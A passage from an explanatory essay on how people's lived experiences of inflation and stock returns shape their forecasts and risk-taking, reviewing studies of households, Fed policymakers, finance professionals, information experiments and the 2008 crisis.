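Their alternative is that people forecast by remembering, and that current inflation affects what they remember. In Malmendier and Nagel's model, the weight of a past year depends only on how long ago it was and how old the person is. In the selective-recall model, it also depends on what is happening now. The weight of a remembered quarter is proportional to

exp[ −a × (remembered − current inflation)² − b × (remembered − lifetime average)² − timing ]

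where a and b are positive numbers, and the timing term favours the most recent and the earliest memories over those in between. The forecast is the weighted average of everything the person has lived through since the age of 16. High inflation in one's youth may have little influence for decades, and then a great deal once prices start rising quickly again.

An invented example shows how this can make the old react first. Leave out timing and the lifetime average, and suppose that a memory 8 points away from current inflation gets 15% of the weight of one that matches it. An older woman remembers 90 quarters of 2% inflation and 10 quarters of 10%. While inflation is 2%, her bad memories hardly count and she forecasts 2.1%. When it jumps to 10%, her forecast becomes

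(90 × 0.15 × 2 + 10 × 10) / (90 × 0.15 + 10) = 5.4%.

A younger man has 40 quarters of memories, all of 2% inflation, so he still forecasts 2%. After a year of 10% inflation, he also has four quarters of high inflation to recall, and his forecast rises to 5.2%, while the older woman's is now 6.1%. If they had weighted all their memories equally, her forecast would have risen only from 2.8% to 3.1% over the year, and his from 2.0% to 2.7%.

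Gennaioli and colleagues tested the model on nearly 230,000 answers to the Michigan survey and 140,000 to the New York survey. In both, people expected higher inflation when current inflation resembled the high-inflation periods they had lived through. Resemblance to their lifetime average had a clear effect in the Michigan data but not in the New York data.

In the 2024 draft, Gennaioli and colleagues also compared the full model with a version without similarity. That version predicted too small a rise in expectations in 2021 for every age group, while the full model captured the rapid increase. They then estimated both versions on data up to June 2022 and used them to predict expectations until February 2024. The full model followed the decline, but the version without similarity was too rigid to do so.

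These comparisons favour selective recall, but less decisively than they seem to. The version that did worse has no term for current inflation, so we can't tell from its failure whether people were remembering the 1970s or believed that high inflation tends to last. Similarity also adds very little to the explanation of individual answers, raising the share of variation explained in the Michigan data from 9.1% to 9.3%. The model is most useful for explaining when expectations moved and who moved first.

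A separate finding is harder to reconcile with Malmendier and Nagel's account. Respondents to the New York survey give a single inflation forecast and also assign probabilities to ten ranges, from severe deflation (falling prices) to inflation of more than 12%. Someone with consistent beliefs should arrive at about the same figure both ways, but the single forecasts average 5.0% and those implied by the probabilities average only 4.0%. Gennaioli and colleagues argue that few people have lived through falling prices, so the possibility doesn't occur to them until a question mentions it. A model in which each person has one forecasting rule can't explain the gap.

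Yet the selective-recall model also draws only on a person's own lifetime. The disagreement is over whether the influence of an old experience fades steadily or can return. If it can return, a survey taken in a calm period will underestimate how much past experiences can still affect people's expectations.

Looking to similar past episodes can also be a good way to forecast. Stevanović estimated a standard statistical model on all US data from 1960 to 2020, and it predicted inflation of around 3.5% for 2021. When he corrected it by the errors that the same kind of model would have made in 1978–79, the prediction rose to 6.83%, close to the actual 6.93%. The match is partly due to the choice of episode, which is easier to make in hindsight, although Stevanović says he was already using the 1970s as his guide in May 2021.

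He also had two language models, Claude and ChatGPT, forecast inflation while playing either an experienced economist or a young one. The experienced character gave higher forecasts at first, and the gap narrowed as he supplied later data. The models can evidently imitate an experience effect when asked, but each produced both characters' forecasts from the same training, so this doesn't mean that they have one themselves.

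### What people remember

The studies so far assume that people remember, at least roughly, the inflation they have lived through. *Lifetime Memories of Inflation* (Salle, Gorodnichenko and Coibion, 2023) surveyed about 10,000 people in the Netherlands in the winter of 2022–23, when inflation was very high, and asked them about any large rises or falls in inflation they could recall. On average, people of a given age placed these in the right periods. But individual answers varied enormously, and some people got the decade wrong or remembered a different number of episodes from others of the same age.

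This variation allows comparisons between people who lived through the same years. Those who remembered inflation coming down expected lower inflation in future. They were also less certain, mainly because they could imagine it falling a long way. People who remembered inflation going up were more confident in their forecasts, which fits Stevanović's finding that Americans over 60 were less uncertain than younger people throughout the surge. Trust in the European Central Bank was lower among people who recalled more inflationary periods and higher among those who recalled more periods of falling inflation.

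But people who remember past inflation well may also differ in other ways. Someone who follows economic news, for example, may both remember the 1980s better and know that central banks were raising interest rates. Salle and colleagues controlled for age and other characteristics, and also ran an experiment in which they randomly assigned 60% of respondents to play a short game and the other 40% to skip it. Players predicted Dutch inflation year by year, learning the true figure after each guess. One version of the game began in the late 1960s, when inflation was about to climb, another at the end of 1979, before it fell, and a third in the mid-2000s, when it was stable.

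People who played a version with falling or stable inflation lowered their forecasts considerably. The version with rising inflation had little effect, perhaps because everyone was already living through rising inflation. In a follow-up survey between March and May 2023, people who had played the version with falling inflation were more likely to recall having lived through such a period, apparently because the few minutes of guessing had become part of their memories of their own lives.

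The game also gave people information. Anyone who played the 1980s version learned that high Dutch inflation had once come down, which is relevant during a period of inflation. No group read the same figures without playing, so unlike the laboratory study of a stock-market crash, the experiment can't separate the effect of experience from that of information. The game also seems to have been a weak substitute for real experience. Among students who played it in a laboratory in Amsterdam, a much longer version had no more effect than a short one. And playing through a fall in inflation did not make people less certain about the future, whereas remembering a real one did.

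## Do early experiences count for more than recent ones?

In household estimates for share returns and inflation, recent years affect people more than early ones do, and by the age of 60 the difference is large. The early years still have some effect, but these estimates contradict the way people often sum up this research, which is that what you live through when you are young affects you most.

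### The weights over a 60-year life

In the formula for share returns, the weight of a year is proportional to the person's age at the time, raised to the power λ. Adding up the weights from birth to some age A gives that period's share of the total, which is very nearly

(A / age)^(λ + 1)

Under the learning rule for inflation, each new quarter takes a fraction θ / age of the total weight and reduces the weight on all earlier quarters by that fraction. Repeating this from age A to the current age leaves experiences up to age A with about (A / age)^θ of the total weight.

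For a 60-year-old with λ at 1.3, the first 20 years of life get (20/60)^2.3, or about 8%, of the total weight. The last 20 years get 1 − (40/60)^2.3, or about 61%.

| Weighting for a 60-year-old | Birth to 20 | 20 to 40 | 40 to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year equal | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Share returns, λ = 1.3 | 8% | 31% | 61% |
| Inflation, θ = 3.044 | 3.5% | 26% | 71% |

The first 20 years could outweigh the last 20 only if λ were below zero. For people's stated willingness to take financial risk, Malmendier and Nagel estimate λ at about 1.5, with a standard error of 0.3, which rules this out.

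Counting early childhood makes little difference. Malmendier and Nagel's weighting parameter λ for stock ownership is much lower if experience begins at age 10 instead of at birth, but the weight on the years before 20 rises only from 9% to 11%, and the last 20 years still get 51%, down from 58%.

### Why the young still react more strongly

This is consistent with the finding that young people respond more to a crash or a burst of inflation. As in the forecast for the 2008 crash, a shock takes up more of a short history than of a long one, and later years dilute it. With λ at 1.3, a crash at age 25 makes up 9% of a person's weighted average at first but only 1.2% by age 60, about a third of the most recent year's weight.

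Recency weighting alone can make a past crash affect people more if they were young when it happened. Suppose the same crash hits a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old. Fifteen years later, it makes up 3.0% of the younger person's average and 2.3% of the older person's. The two shares would become equal only after about 30 years, when the older person would be 90. So if a survey finds that a long-past depression mainly affects people who were young at the time, this doesn't show that experiences in youth carry extra weight. Evidence for a formative age has to show either that a person's early adulthood outweighs their own later years, or that what they learned then fades more slowly than the formula allows.

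### Three hypotheses about age

Psychologists were debating formative ages long before economists began estimating λ. Giuliano and Spilimbergo (2024), in *Aggregate Shocks and the Formation of Preferences and Beliefs*, describe three hypotheses:

- Impressionable years: people form their core attitudes mainly between about 18 and 25, and change little afterwards.
- Increasing persistence: people are most open to change when they are young, and become gradually more set in their views for the rest of their lives.
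- Lifelong openness: people of every age keep changing their attitudes in response to their surroundings.

The learning rule for inflation most resembles the increasing persistence hypothesis. Its gain falls from 4.2% a quarter at age 18 to 2.9% at 26, 2.2% at 34 and 1.3% at 60, with no sudden drop after 25. The rule also specifies how quickly the influence of an old experience fades, which the psychological hypotheses do not specify.

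The best-known early evidence for impressionable years comes from Krosnick and Alwin (1989), in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*. They used American election surveys that questioned the same 1,132 adults in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and another 1,320 in 1972, 1974 and 1976. They divided the adults into age bands, beginning with 18–25 and 26–33, and estimated how stable political attitudes were in each band. The youngest adults changed their views most, and the likelihood of change dropped sharply after that first band instead of declining gradually over a lifetime.

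Giuliano and Spilimbergo point out that the study had small age bands, didn't control for other characteristics, and couldn't separate the effect of being young from the effect of belonging to a particular generation. It also included nobody under 18. The study shows when people change their minds, but not that events at that age stay with them.

Young adults might also change their views more because more happens to them, such as leaving home, starting work and meeting new people. Dinas (2013), in *Opening "Openness to Change"*, addressed this by studying reactions to Watergate, the scandal that forced President Nixon to resign. With exposure held constant, young adults still reacted more strongly. This supports the view that they give more weight to new information, but a gradual fall in that weight would also produce this result.

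People also tend to remember the events of their youth. Giuliano and Spilimbergo describe a 1985 survey in which Schuman and Scott asked 1,140 Americans to name important national or world events of the past 50 years. The people most likely to name the Second World War had been 16 to 24 during it, and those most likely to name the Vietnam War had been 15 to 27. But an event that people consider important may not affect their later decisions.

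### Growing up in a recession

One of the most prominent economic studies of impressionable years has been retracted. In *Growing Up in a Recession*, Giuliano and Spilimbergo (2009) reported that people who had experienced a recession in early adulthood tended to believe for life that success depends more on luck, and were more likely to favour government redistribution. They mainly used the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their attitudes since 1972, along with a survey of the high-school class of 1972 and another covering 37 countries.

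In January 2023, The Review of Economic Studies retracted the version it published in 2014. A new analysis of very similar data did not support the original results, and the likely cause was a coding error. The original code and data are no longer available.

Giuliano and Spilimbergo have since redone the study with more years and more countries. People who come of age in a recession also share everything else that happened to their generation, so the recession's effect is hard to isolate. Because the General Social Survey records where each person lived at age 16, Giuliano and Spilimbergo can compare people born in the same year who grew up in different regions, one in a slump and the other in a boom. This comparison removes whatever their generation had in common.

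The new version again finds that late adolescence and early adulthood matter most and that the effect lasts, but the effect is now in the opposite direction. People who went through a severe recession when young are more likely to vote for a right-leaning party and less likely to support redistribution. The effect is also small. When the measure of recession experience is one standard deviation higher, voting for a Democratic president is 0.017 standard deviations lower, which is less than one percentage point if the vote is evenly split. The corresponding figure for being unemployed is 0.019.

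An independent replication makes this harder to interpret. Bietenbeck and Thiemann (2023), in *Revisiting the effect of growing up in a recession*, reanalysed the General Social Survey and the international survey. They confirmed the original claim that a recession in youth goes with more support for redistribution, and found support for it in a different international survey programme too. The original study's other results held up less clearly. Both teams think that early recessions matter, but they disagree about which way these push people. Researchers could know the timing of a real effect and still dispute its direction, but the dispute is a good reason not to put much weight on these studies.

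### Other evidence for a formative age

In their 2025 review in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, Giuliano and Spilimbergo conclude more broadly that shocks in young adulthood have stronger and longer-lasting effects than shocks at other ages. This conclusion rests on only part of the research they cover. They found no studies that compare ages for wars or terrorist attacks, and only one that does so for trade. Several of the studies that focus on young adulthood, including those on epidemics and on attitudes to immigrants, use the same method as Giuliano and Spilimbergo's own work on recessions.

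Tabellini and Magistretti's study of trade covers 74 countries. People whose countries traded more with democracies became more supportive of democracy. The effect was largest for those exposed between the ages of 20 and 28, and it persisted as they got older.

A study of Israeli kibbutzim by Abramitzky and colleagues gives better evidence on whether early lessons fade. Kibbutzim are collective communities with socialist roots, and a financial crisis between 1989 and 1996 hit some of them much harder than others. Members of the worst-hit communities moved to the political right, at first about equally at all ages, but the shift lasted only among the younger cohorts. This fits the impressionable-years hypothesis better than recency weighting, which would predict a large initial gap between young and old that narrows over the years.

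Most of this evidence concerns politics and trust, while the evidence for recency weighting concerns share returns and inflation. These kinds of belief may well behave differently, because people see new prices every week that can correct a mistaken idea of inflation but get no comparable evidence that their view of redistribution was wrong.

### Could the household estimates have missed a peak?

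Giuliano and Spilimbergo also question the weighting curve used in the household studies, because people may be particularly sensitive at certain ages. The objection is fair, since a curve with one parameter can only rise, fall or stay flat over a lifetime. It cannot peak between 18 and 25, so any real peak at those ages would be hidden in the overall slope.

As a rough calculation, suppose a 60-year-old's weights follow the curve with λ at 1.3, except that each year from 18 to 25 counts double. Those eight years then have 15% of the total weight instead of 8%. A one-parameter curve with the same average age has a λ of about 1.05. The difference of 0.25 is smaller than the standard error of 0.3 that Malmendier and Nagel report for stated risk-taking, so their estimate could look much the same whether or not young adulthood counts double. Even with the doubling, the last 20 years have 56%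 of the weight.

Malmendier and Nagel also tried more flexible, quadratic weights, which can form a hump or a U-shape, and found that a steady decline into the past fitted best. This is evidence against early adulthood outweighing every other period. It is weaker evidence against a smaller peak, because a quadratic curve can change direction only once. If recent years also counted heavily, the weights would have to change direction twice, falling from recent years back to middle age, rising for early adulthood and falling again towards childhood. A modest formative period could therefore exist alongside recency weighting without either test detecting it.

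### Finance professionals and their first year at work

The clearest evidence that early market experience can outweigh recent experience comes from finance professionals. In *Experience Effects on Wall Street vs. Main Street*, Christoffersen, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) studied 330 of them in Germany. In monthly surveys over 178 months from 2003 to 2017, the professionals made 23,507 forecasts of where Germany's main share index, the DAX, would be in six months.

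Christoffersen and colleagues calculated two histories of DAX returns for each person. The professional history begins when the person started working in finance. The private history begins at the age that best fits the forecasts, which was 23 in the main version. They tested whether a person's forecasts changed as their experienced returns changed, after removing that person's usual optimism or pessimism and anything that affected all forecasters in the same month.

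With the same one-parameter curve as in the household studies, λ is 3.3 for private experience, so recent years count most, but −0.8 for professional experience, so the earliest years count most. Professional experience also has a larger effect. When its weighted average falls by one percentage point, the expected return falls by about one point, compared with about a quarter of a point for private experience.

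Christoffersen and colleagues also used a more flexible curve with two parameters, γ and δ, adapted from one that the economist Drazen Prelec devised for probabilities. If p is the fraction of a career that has passed by some point, the returns up to that point have a share of

exp[ −(−ln p)^γ / δ ]

When both parameters equal 1, this is p, and all years count equally. The estimates for professional experience are about 0.81 for γ and 1.89 for δ. They imply that the first year in finance has 67% of the weight after two years, 50% after four and 28% after 21, the median length of experience in the data. Equal weighting would give it about 5% after 21 years. The latest year then has about 4.5%, close to an equal share, so the professionals do not ignore recent returns, but they give the first year about six times as much weight as the latest.

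This could matter a good deal in practice, because about half of these professionals started in a year when the market rose or fell by more than 20%. Christoffersen and colleagues calculate that someone who began during a crash like the one in 2008 might need more than 45 years to get over the resulting pessimism, and most people have retired by then.

The finding for private experience is weaker. The estimates are significant only at the 10% level, and the weights from the two-parameter curve can't be distinguished from equal weights. Private and professional experience also overlap heavily, since the average professional started work at 24. Christoffersen and colleagues can separate them because some people started at 19 and others at 29, but they test each history in its own model. The two models explain the forecasts almost equally well (38.1% of the variation for professional experience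 and 38.2% for private), so there is little reason to prefer one description to the other based on these data.

The 28% figure also depends on the shape of the curve. Only about a tenth of the forecasts came from people with nine years' experience or less, and the survey followed nobody for more than 15 years. On this curve, the first year's weight falls only from 28% after 21 years to 20% after 55, so the estimate relies heavily on slow changes late in people's careers.

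A further test suggests that starting the job matters. Christoffersen and colleagues changed the assumed start date of professional experience. The estimated effect was small and no longer statistically significant when they moved the date two years earlier, and it shrank when they moved it one or two years later. With the two-parameter curve, however, starting one year early worked just as well as using the true date, so the test can't show exactly when the extra weight begins.

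### Forecasting in the laboratory

To find out what about professional work might cause this, Christoffersen and colleagues ran an experiment with 741 American investors, whose average age was 42. Each participant saw ten yearly returns on a risky asset, one at a time, and then decided how much to invest in it. The returns were random and different for every person, so the early ones contained no more information than the late ones.

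While watching, one group of 233 participants predicted the asset's next value each time and then saw whether they were right. A second group of 242 predicted the average forecast of the other participants. The remaining 266 only had to recall the previous value, a task meant to resemble how a private individual follows the market. All three groups earned money for accurate answers.

Only the people who predicted the next value favoured early returns. When they invested, the first five returns had 68% of the weight and the last one had 1.2%, compared with the 10% it would have under equal weighting. In the other two groups, the weights did not differ significantly from equal. The experiment therefore supports the primacy weighting found among professionals, but not the recency weighting found for their private experience. However, people in the recall group gave more weight to extreme returns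 and to those they had looked at for longer, regardless of when these occurred.

The experimental results do not exactly match those for the professionals, for whom the first year stands out. With the experimental estimates, the two-parameter formula gives the first return only about 3% of the weight, and the third and fourth about 18% each. The laboratory result is therefore better described as neglect of the latest returns than as a lasting first impression.

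People in the forecasting group also gave more weight to returns they had predicted well than to returns that were much higher or lower than they expected. Christoffersen and colleagues take this as a sign of model-free learning. Whatever the mechanism, youth can't explain the result, since most participants were well past 25 and everyone went through the whole sequence in one sitting. Youth may not explain the result for the professionals either. Their first year in finance often fell in their early twenties, but it may have had extra weight because they were new to forecasting, as they would have been if they had started at 40.

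## Can information or new experience undo an old lesson?

Malmendier doubts that good information stops people from relying on their own past. It should if they do so only because they know little about anyone else's.

Members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, are the best people to test this on because they know a good deal of economic history and get a detailed forecast from the Federal Reserve's staff before each meeting. In *The Making of Hawks and Doves*, Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2017) tested whether the inflation members have lived through still affects how they vote, speak and forecast. The figures here are from the working paper, and the 2021 journal version reports the same main findings.

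### The rate-setters

Malmendier and colleagues used the learning rule for inflation to calculate a personal forecast for each committee member. They kept θ at 3.044, the value estimated from household surveys, rather than fitting it to the votes. They then compared members who attended the same meeting and had the same staff forecast. Because members tend to be close in age, their personal forecasts typically differ by only about 0.1 percentage points.

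Even this small difference is associated with noticeably different voting. Between 1951 and 2014, members other than the chair cast 6,707 votes, of which 4.0% were dissents in favour of tighter policy ("hawkish") and 2.4% were dissents in favour of looser policy ("dovish"). When a member's personal forecast was 0.1 points higher, the chance of a hawkish dissent rose by 1.2 points and the chance of a dovish one fell by 0.8 points. Each change is about a third of the usual rate for that type of dissent.

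Votes became less informative after November 1993, when the Federal Reserve agreed to publish transcripts of the meetings. Its Washington-based governors dissented only six times in the next twenty years. Malmendier and colleagues therefore also studied 4,298 speeches, counting hawkish phrases such as "high inflation" against dovish ones such as "slow growth". Members with higher personal forecasts sounded slightly more hawkish.

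The speeches also help test whether education, rather than experience, explains the results. Bordo and Istrefi (2018), in *Perceived FOMC*, found that a policymaker's education and time of birth both have predictable effects on decisions. People of the same age often learned the same economics, and someone who studied in the 1970s probably heard a lot about the dangers of inflation. Controlling for school, degree and subject did not change the voting results, but those controls can't capture what a professor taught in a particular year. The speeches let Malmendier and colleagues compare each member with the same member at other times. The link between experience and tone held up, and education can't explain it because each member's education had stayed the same.

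The clearest measure of how much information influences members' forecasts comes from 383 inflation forecasts they submitted between 1992 and 2004. On average, members gave 63% of the weight to the staff forecast and 37% to a forecast based on their own experience. If the staff predict 2% and a member's experience suggests 4%, the member will forecast about 2.7%. A stricter comparison, limited to forecasts from the same meeting, raises the weight on experience to 81%, but its standard error is 40 points, so it is consistent with the lower figure. An earlier study by Christina and David Romer found that the committee made its predictions less accurate by departing from the staff forecast, so the members' experience does not seem to have improved their judgement.

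Malmendier and colleagues also estimate that interest rates in the 2000s would often have been 0.5 to 1 percentage point lower if the committee had relied on the staff forecast alone. This is their least secure result, because it is based on 80 quarterly observations and an assumed formula for how the committee sets rates, and it ignores how the economy would have responded to lower rates.

### Henry Wallich

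Henry Wallich, a Federal Reserve governor from 1974 to 1986, had lived through far worse inflation than America's. He was born into a family of bankers in Germany in 1914 and was a child during the hyperinflation of the early 1920s. In 1923, prices there rose by tens of thousands of per cent a month. He emigrated to the United States in the 1930s. As a governor, he dissented 27 times, more than anyone else in the Federal Reserve's history. The voting data include 26 of these dissents, and in 24 of them he wanted tighter policy.

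For a 60-year-old, the learning rule gives everything up to the age of 10 only about 0.4% of the total weight, but inflation in Wallich's childhood was so high that even this would produce an absurd forecast. Malmendier and colleagues therefore estimated a separate effect for him. He was 8 points more likely to cast a hawkish dissent than his other characteristics would predict, and 5 points less likely to cast a dovish one. We can't tell from one man whether the hyperinflation was the reason. But if it was, fifty years of other experience and a governor's access to information had not removed its influence.

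### Telling people the facts

Most people know much less about inflation than a central banker does, so a simple fact could change their minds a great deal. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber (2022), in *Monetary Policy Communications and Their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations*, tested this on nearly 20,000 Americans in 2018, when inflation was a little over 2% and most people expected higher inflation. They asked everyone for a forecast, gave randomly chosen groups different things to read and a control group nothing, and then asked for another forecast. They asked again three and six months later.

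The table shows how far each group's forecasts had moved, in percentage points, compared with the control group's. The standard errors are all about 0.1.

| What people read | At once | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation over the past year was 2.3% | −1.03 | −0.03 | +0.20 |
| The Federal Reserve aims for 2% | −0.99 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| The Federal Reserve forecasts 1.9% | −1.07 | −0.24 | +0.14 |
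| The full statement from a rate-setting meeting | −1.19 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| A *USA Today* article about the meeting | −0.44 | −0.12 | +0.09 |
| Petrol prices have risen sharply | +1.48 | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| The US population grew by 2% over three years | −0.22 | −0.10 | +0.03 |

A single sentence about inflation lowered people's forecasts by a point, but most of this effect was gone after three months and all of it after six. The Federal Reserve's target and forecast affected people's forecasts for slightly longer than the past inflation rate did, perhaps because people found them more informative about the future. The newspaper article was easier to read than the official statement but had less than half the effect. Coibion and colleagues think this is because people trusted it less.

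Forgetting seems to explain much of the fading. Three months after reading about the 2% target, people gave a lower figure for it than they otherwise would have, but by six months the difference was small and statistically unclear. Forgetting can't explain all of the fading, however. After six months, people who had read the past inflation rate still remembered a little of what they had read, putting that rate about 0.2 points lower than they otherwise would have, but their forecasts were no longer any lower.

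Some of the apparent immediate learning comes from seeing a number and being asked again. In the control group, people whose first inflation forecasts differed by one point gave second forecasts that differed by 0.66 points on average, partly because the second question was worded differently. Among people who had read the Federal Reserve's forecast, the difference shrank to 0.20 points, so they had largely replaced their own views with the official one. But it also shrank to 0.43 points among people who had read only about population growth, which tells them almost nothing about inflation.

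People did act on what they had learned. Coibion and colleagues had the households' survey answers and scanner records of their shopping. When information raised a household's inflation forecast, its monthly spending rose over the next six months, while its purchases of cars, houses and other expensive items fell. So even a temporary change in beliefs can affect behaviour. But the study doesn't show whether someone who avoids shares because of an old crash would buy them after reading about average returns, since changing your grocery shopping is much easier than starting to invest.

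The trial also did not directly compare people with different inflation histories. However, most kinds of people reacted to a given fact in much the same way if they started with the same forecast, and people disagreed less after reading it. So information probably narrows the gap between generations, but only for a few months.

### When a fact has no effect

If people hear a fact and don't change their forecast, they may be ignoring it, or they may already know it. Weber, Candia and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me Something I Don't Already Know*, combined many such trials from different countries and years to find out which. In their model, the average weight people give to a new fact is

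share who don't already know it × weight given to it by those who don't

Suppose that people who don't know the inflation rate give it 80% of the weight when they learn it, and people who already know it give it no additional weight. If 10% of the population already know it, the average weight is 72%. If 60% know it, the average falls to 32%, even though those who didn't know it still give it 80%.

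The trials fit this account. Facts about inflation had a large effect on firms' forecasts in New Zealand between 2014 and 2019, when inflation was low. In Uruguay, where inflation was around 8%, they had no effect on firms' short-term forecasts. In the United States and the euro area, people responded strongly in 2018 and much less as inflation rose after 2021. Over the same period, households' estimates of current inflation went from far too high to about right. Weber and colleagues also considered whether people had become more certain of their views, lost trust in the statistics or changed their minds about how long inflation lasts, but concluded that prior knowledge explains the pattern best.

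The change was smaller for the Federal Reserve's target than for the recent inflation rate. People can learn from shops and the news that prices are rising, but rising prices don't show them what the central bank is trying to achieve.

### Living under new conditions

New experience may be able to undo an old lesson when a single fact can't. Stevanović credits it with closing the gap between older and younger Americans' inflation forecasts by 2024. Younger Americans had also seen three years of news about inflation, so the evidence doesn't separate experience from information. Either way, they had time to change their views, and constant reminders kept inflation in mind.

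The weighting formulas give a rough idea of how long this should take. Suppose conditions change permanently when a person reaches a certain age. The table shows how many years must pass before life under the new conditions has half, and then nine-tenths, of the weight in that person's average. The first figure uses the estimate for inflation (θ = 3.044) and the second uses the estimate for share returns (λ = 1.3).

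| Age when conditions change | Years until half the weight | Years until nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 or 7 | 23 or 34 |
| 40 | 10 or 14 | 45 or 69 |
| 60 | 15 or 21 | 68 or 103 |

By these estimates, people who are young when conditions change should be halfway to a new view within a few years, but most people already in middle age will never fully adopt it. This is consistent with immigrants still buying homes to protect against the kind of inflation their country of origin had.

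German reunification offers a test of a different kind of belief, about what the state should provide. East Germans spent four decades in a communist state that provided jobs, housing and pensions, then abruptly came under West German institutions in 1990. In *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) used surveys from 1997 and 2002 that asked whether the state should look after people who are ill, old or out of work. East Germans were more likely than West Germans to say yes, even after the study controlled for income and other reasons they might want state support. The difference was greatest among older people, who had lived under communism the longest.

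The gap was already closing, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that it would disappear in one to two generations, or about 20 to 40 years. Part of the narrowing comes from older people dying and younger ones growing up after reunification, but they attribute most of it to individuals changing their views. The estimate is of the same order as the table's figures for people who were 20 when conditions changed, though nobody fitted either formula to attitudes of this kind.

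The forecast of up to 40 years is based on two surveys five years apart and assumes that the gap will keep closing at a similar rate. Progress may slow if the most flexible people change their views first. The comparison also assumes that East and West Germans would have held similar views without communism. Millions left East Germany before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and they probably liked state control less than those who stayed. Their departure could explain part of the original gap, but it less easily explains why the gap then narrowed.

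East Germans drew different lessons from living under communism. Giuliano and Spilimbergo describe a study by Christine Laudenbach and colleagues in which East Germans who associated their experiences of communism with positive emotions invested more in companies from communist countries and less in American ones, while those with negative associations did the opposite. An average taken over years of life can't capture this difference, because people of the same age had spent the same number of years under communism.

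### No updating, slow updating and updating that fades

Suppose people expect 6% inflation when the evidence points to 2%. If they don't update at all, they will still say 6% after seeing the evidence. If they update slowly, they might say 5.6% at first and a little less each time they see more evidence. If they update but the effect fades, they might say 3% right after seeing the evidence and 6% again six months later.

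When the effect of information fades over time, the timing of a survey can mislead researchers. If they surveyed people only on the day they read the facts, they would think the information had solved the problem, but if they surveyed them only after six months, they would think people had learned nothing.

In the trials with American households, people updated their beliefs, but the effect faded. East Germans seem to have updated slowly, since their views moved steadily towards those in the West over several years. The rate-setters' speeches also suggest that people's views keep changing with experience, even late in their careers. In their forecasts, the rate-setters readily take in new information but give it only part of the weight.

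These studies offer little evidence that some people don't update at all. The Uruguayan firms came closest to not updating, but they probably already knew the inflation rate. To show resistance, a researcher would have to establish that the fact was new to people, that they understood and believed it, and that their forecasts still didn't change.

The difference matters for how to correct an outdated belief. Coibion and colleagues advise central banks to repeat their messages, which makes sense if people forget them. But their trial gave people each fact only once, so it can't show whether repetition would make the effect last or only renew it for another few months.

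## Do experiences change beliefs or preferences?

People who have lived through poor stock market returns own fewer shares, either because they expect shares to do badly or because they have become less willing to take risks. Good evidence about returns could correct expectations that are too low, but it could not reverse a new dislike of risk.

A standard formula, which the economist Robert Merton published in 1969, shows why the two are hard to tell apart. The best fraction of your money to hold in shares is

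expected return above the safe interest rate / (risk aversion × variance)

where variance measures how widely returns swing, and risk aversion is a number that is higher for people who mind risk more. Suppose the variance is 0.04, which means that a typical year's return is about 20 points above or below average. Someone who expects shares to beat the safe rate by 6%, and whose risk aversion is 3, should hold 50% in shares. A bad experience could halve this in either of two ways:

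- More pessimism: 0.03 / (3 × 0.04) = 25%
- More dislike of risk: 0.06 / (6 × 0.04) = 25%

If both people then become convinced that 6% is the right figure, the pessimist goes back to 50% and the other person stays at 25%. If they are offered a bet on a coin toss, the pessimist should accept the same terms as before the bad experience, while the other person should want better ones. Researchers can therefore try to separate changes in beliefs from changes in preferences by asking people what they expect, or by watching them take risks when they know the odds.

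### What people say they expect

Malmendier prefers to start from beliefs because almost every study of experience effects includes direct evidence that beliefs change. For example, people who have experienced share returns one percentage point higher expect returns 0.5 to 0.6 points higher.

A rough calculation suggests that this is enough to explain how people invest. In the American household surveys, experienced returns differed by about 5 points between the 10th and 90th percentiles, so expected returns should differ by 2.6 to 3.1 points. With risk aversion of 3, Merton's formula gives a difference of 21 to 26 points in the fraction held in shares. Even with risk aversion of 9, the difference would be 7 to 8.5 points. The actual difference among shareholders was only 5.7 points, so beliefs could account for all of it without any change in preferences.

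This doesn't prove that they do, because many people don't act immediately when their beliefs change. Maggiori, Ströbel and Giglio found that changes in investors' beliefs don't predict when they trade, but when they trade, their beliefs affect whether they buy or sell, and how much.

Stated expectations might also reflect preferences. Someone who dislikes risk might answer a question about expected returns with the safe return they would accept in place of the risky one. Adam, Matveev and Nagel, in *Do Survey Expectations of Stock Returns Reflect Risk Adjustments?*, point out that survey forecasts would then be close to the safe interest rate, but they are much higher. Cautious people might instead shade their answers towards the worst case, but then forecasts would always be pessimistic, and they are not. These results make it unlikely that survey forecasts mainly measure risk aversion,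 though they don't rule out that frightened people give somewhat gloomier answers.

The other main argument that experiences change beliefs is that bad years for shares make people less willing to invest in shares but not in bonds. A general dislike of risk should affect both, since the prices of long-term bonds also rise and fall. But a person could come to dislike shares in particular without expecting them to do badly. The Finnish depression reduced investment in shares, bond funds and derivatives alike, which is as consistent with a general dislike of risk as with pessimism about the economy.

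Asking people how much risk they would take doesn't show whether experiences changed their beliefs or their preferences. Malmendier and Nagel note that an optimist may say she will take substantial financial risks simply because she expects to earn a lot from them. In their 2009 paper, they declined to choose between the two explanations.

### Risk-taking before and after 2008

The best evidence that a crisis can change preferences comes from customers of a large Italian bank. In *Time Varying Risk Aversion*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2017) used survey answers from the summer of 2007, before the financial crisis, and had the same people questioned again in June 2009. 666 people answered both times.

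The interviewer asked customers to imagine a room with two doors, one hiding €10,000 and the other nothing. They could choose a door, or leave by a service door with a smaller sum for certain. The interviewer raised this sum from €100 until they said they would take it. Opinions about the stock market shouldn't affect the answer, because the odds are fifty-fifty. The median customer would give up the gamble for about €4,000 in 2007, which is €1,000 less than its average payoff, and for €1,500 in 2009. The proportion who said they wanted no risk in their investments rose from 16% to 43%.

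Guiso and colleagues checked several explanations that don't involve a change in preferences:

- **Lost wealth.** People who have lost money may feel less able to afford a gamble. But 295 customers had no losses on their investments, and they became just as cautious as the rest. The average amount they would sacrifice to avoid the gamble rose from €649 to €2,260.
- **Insecure income.** Pensioners and government employees had little reason to worry about their incomes, and their caution increased about as much as other people's.
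- **Pessimism about shares.** The average expected return did fall, from 7.3% to 4.5%. However, there was no clear link between how far a person's expectations fell and how much more cautious they became.

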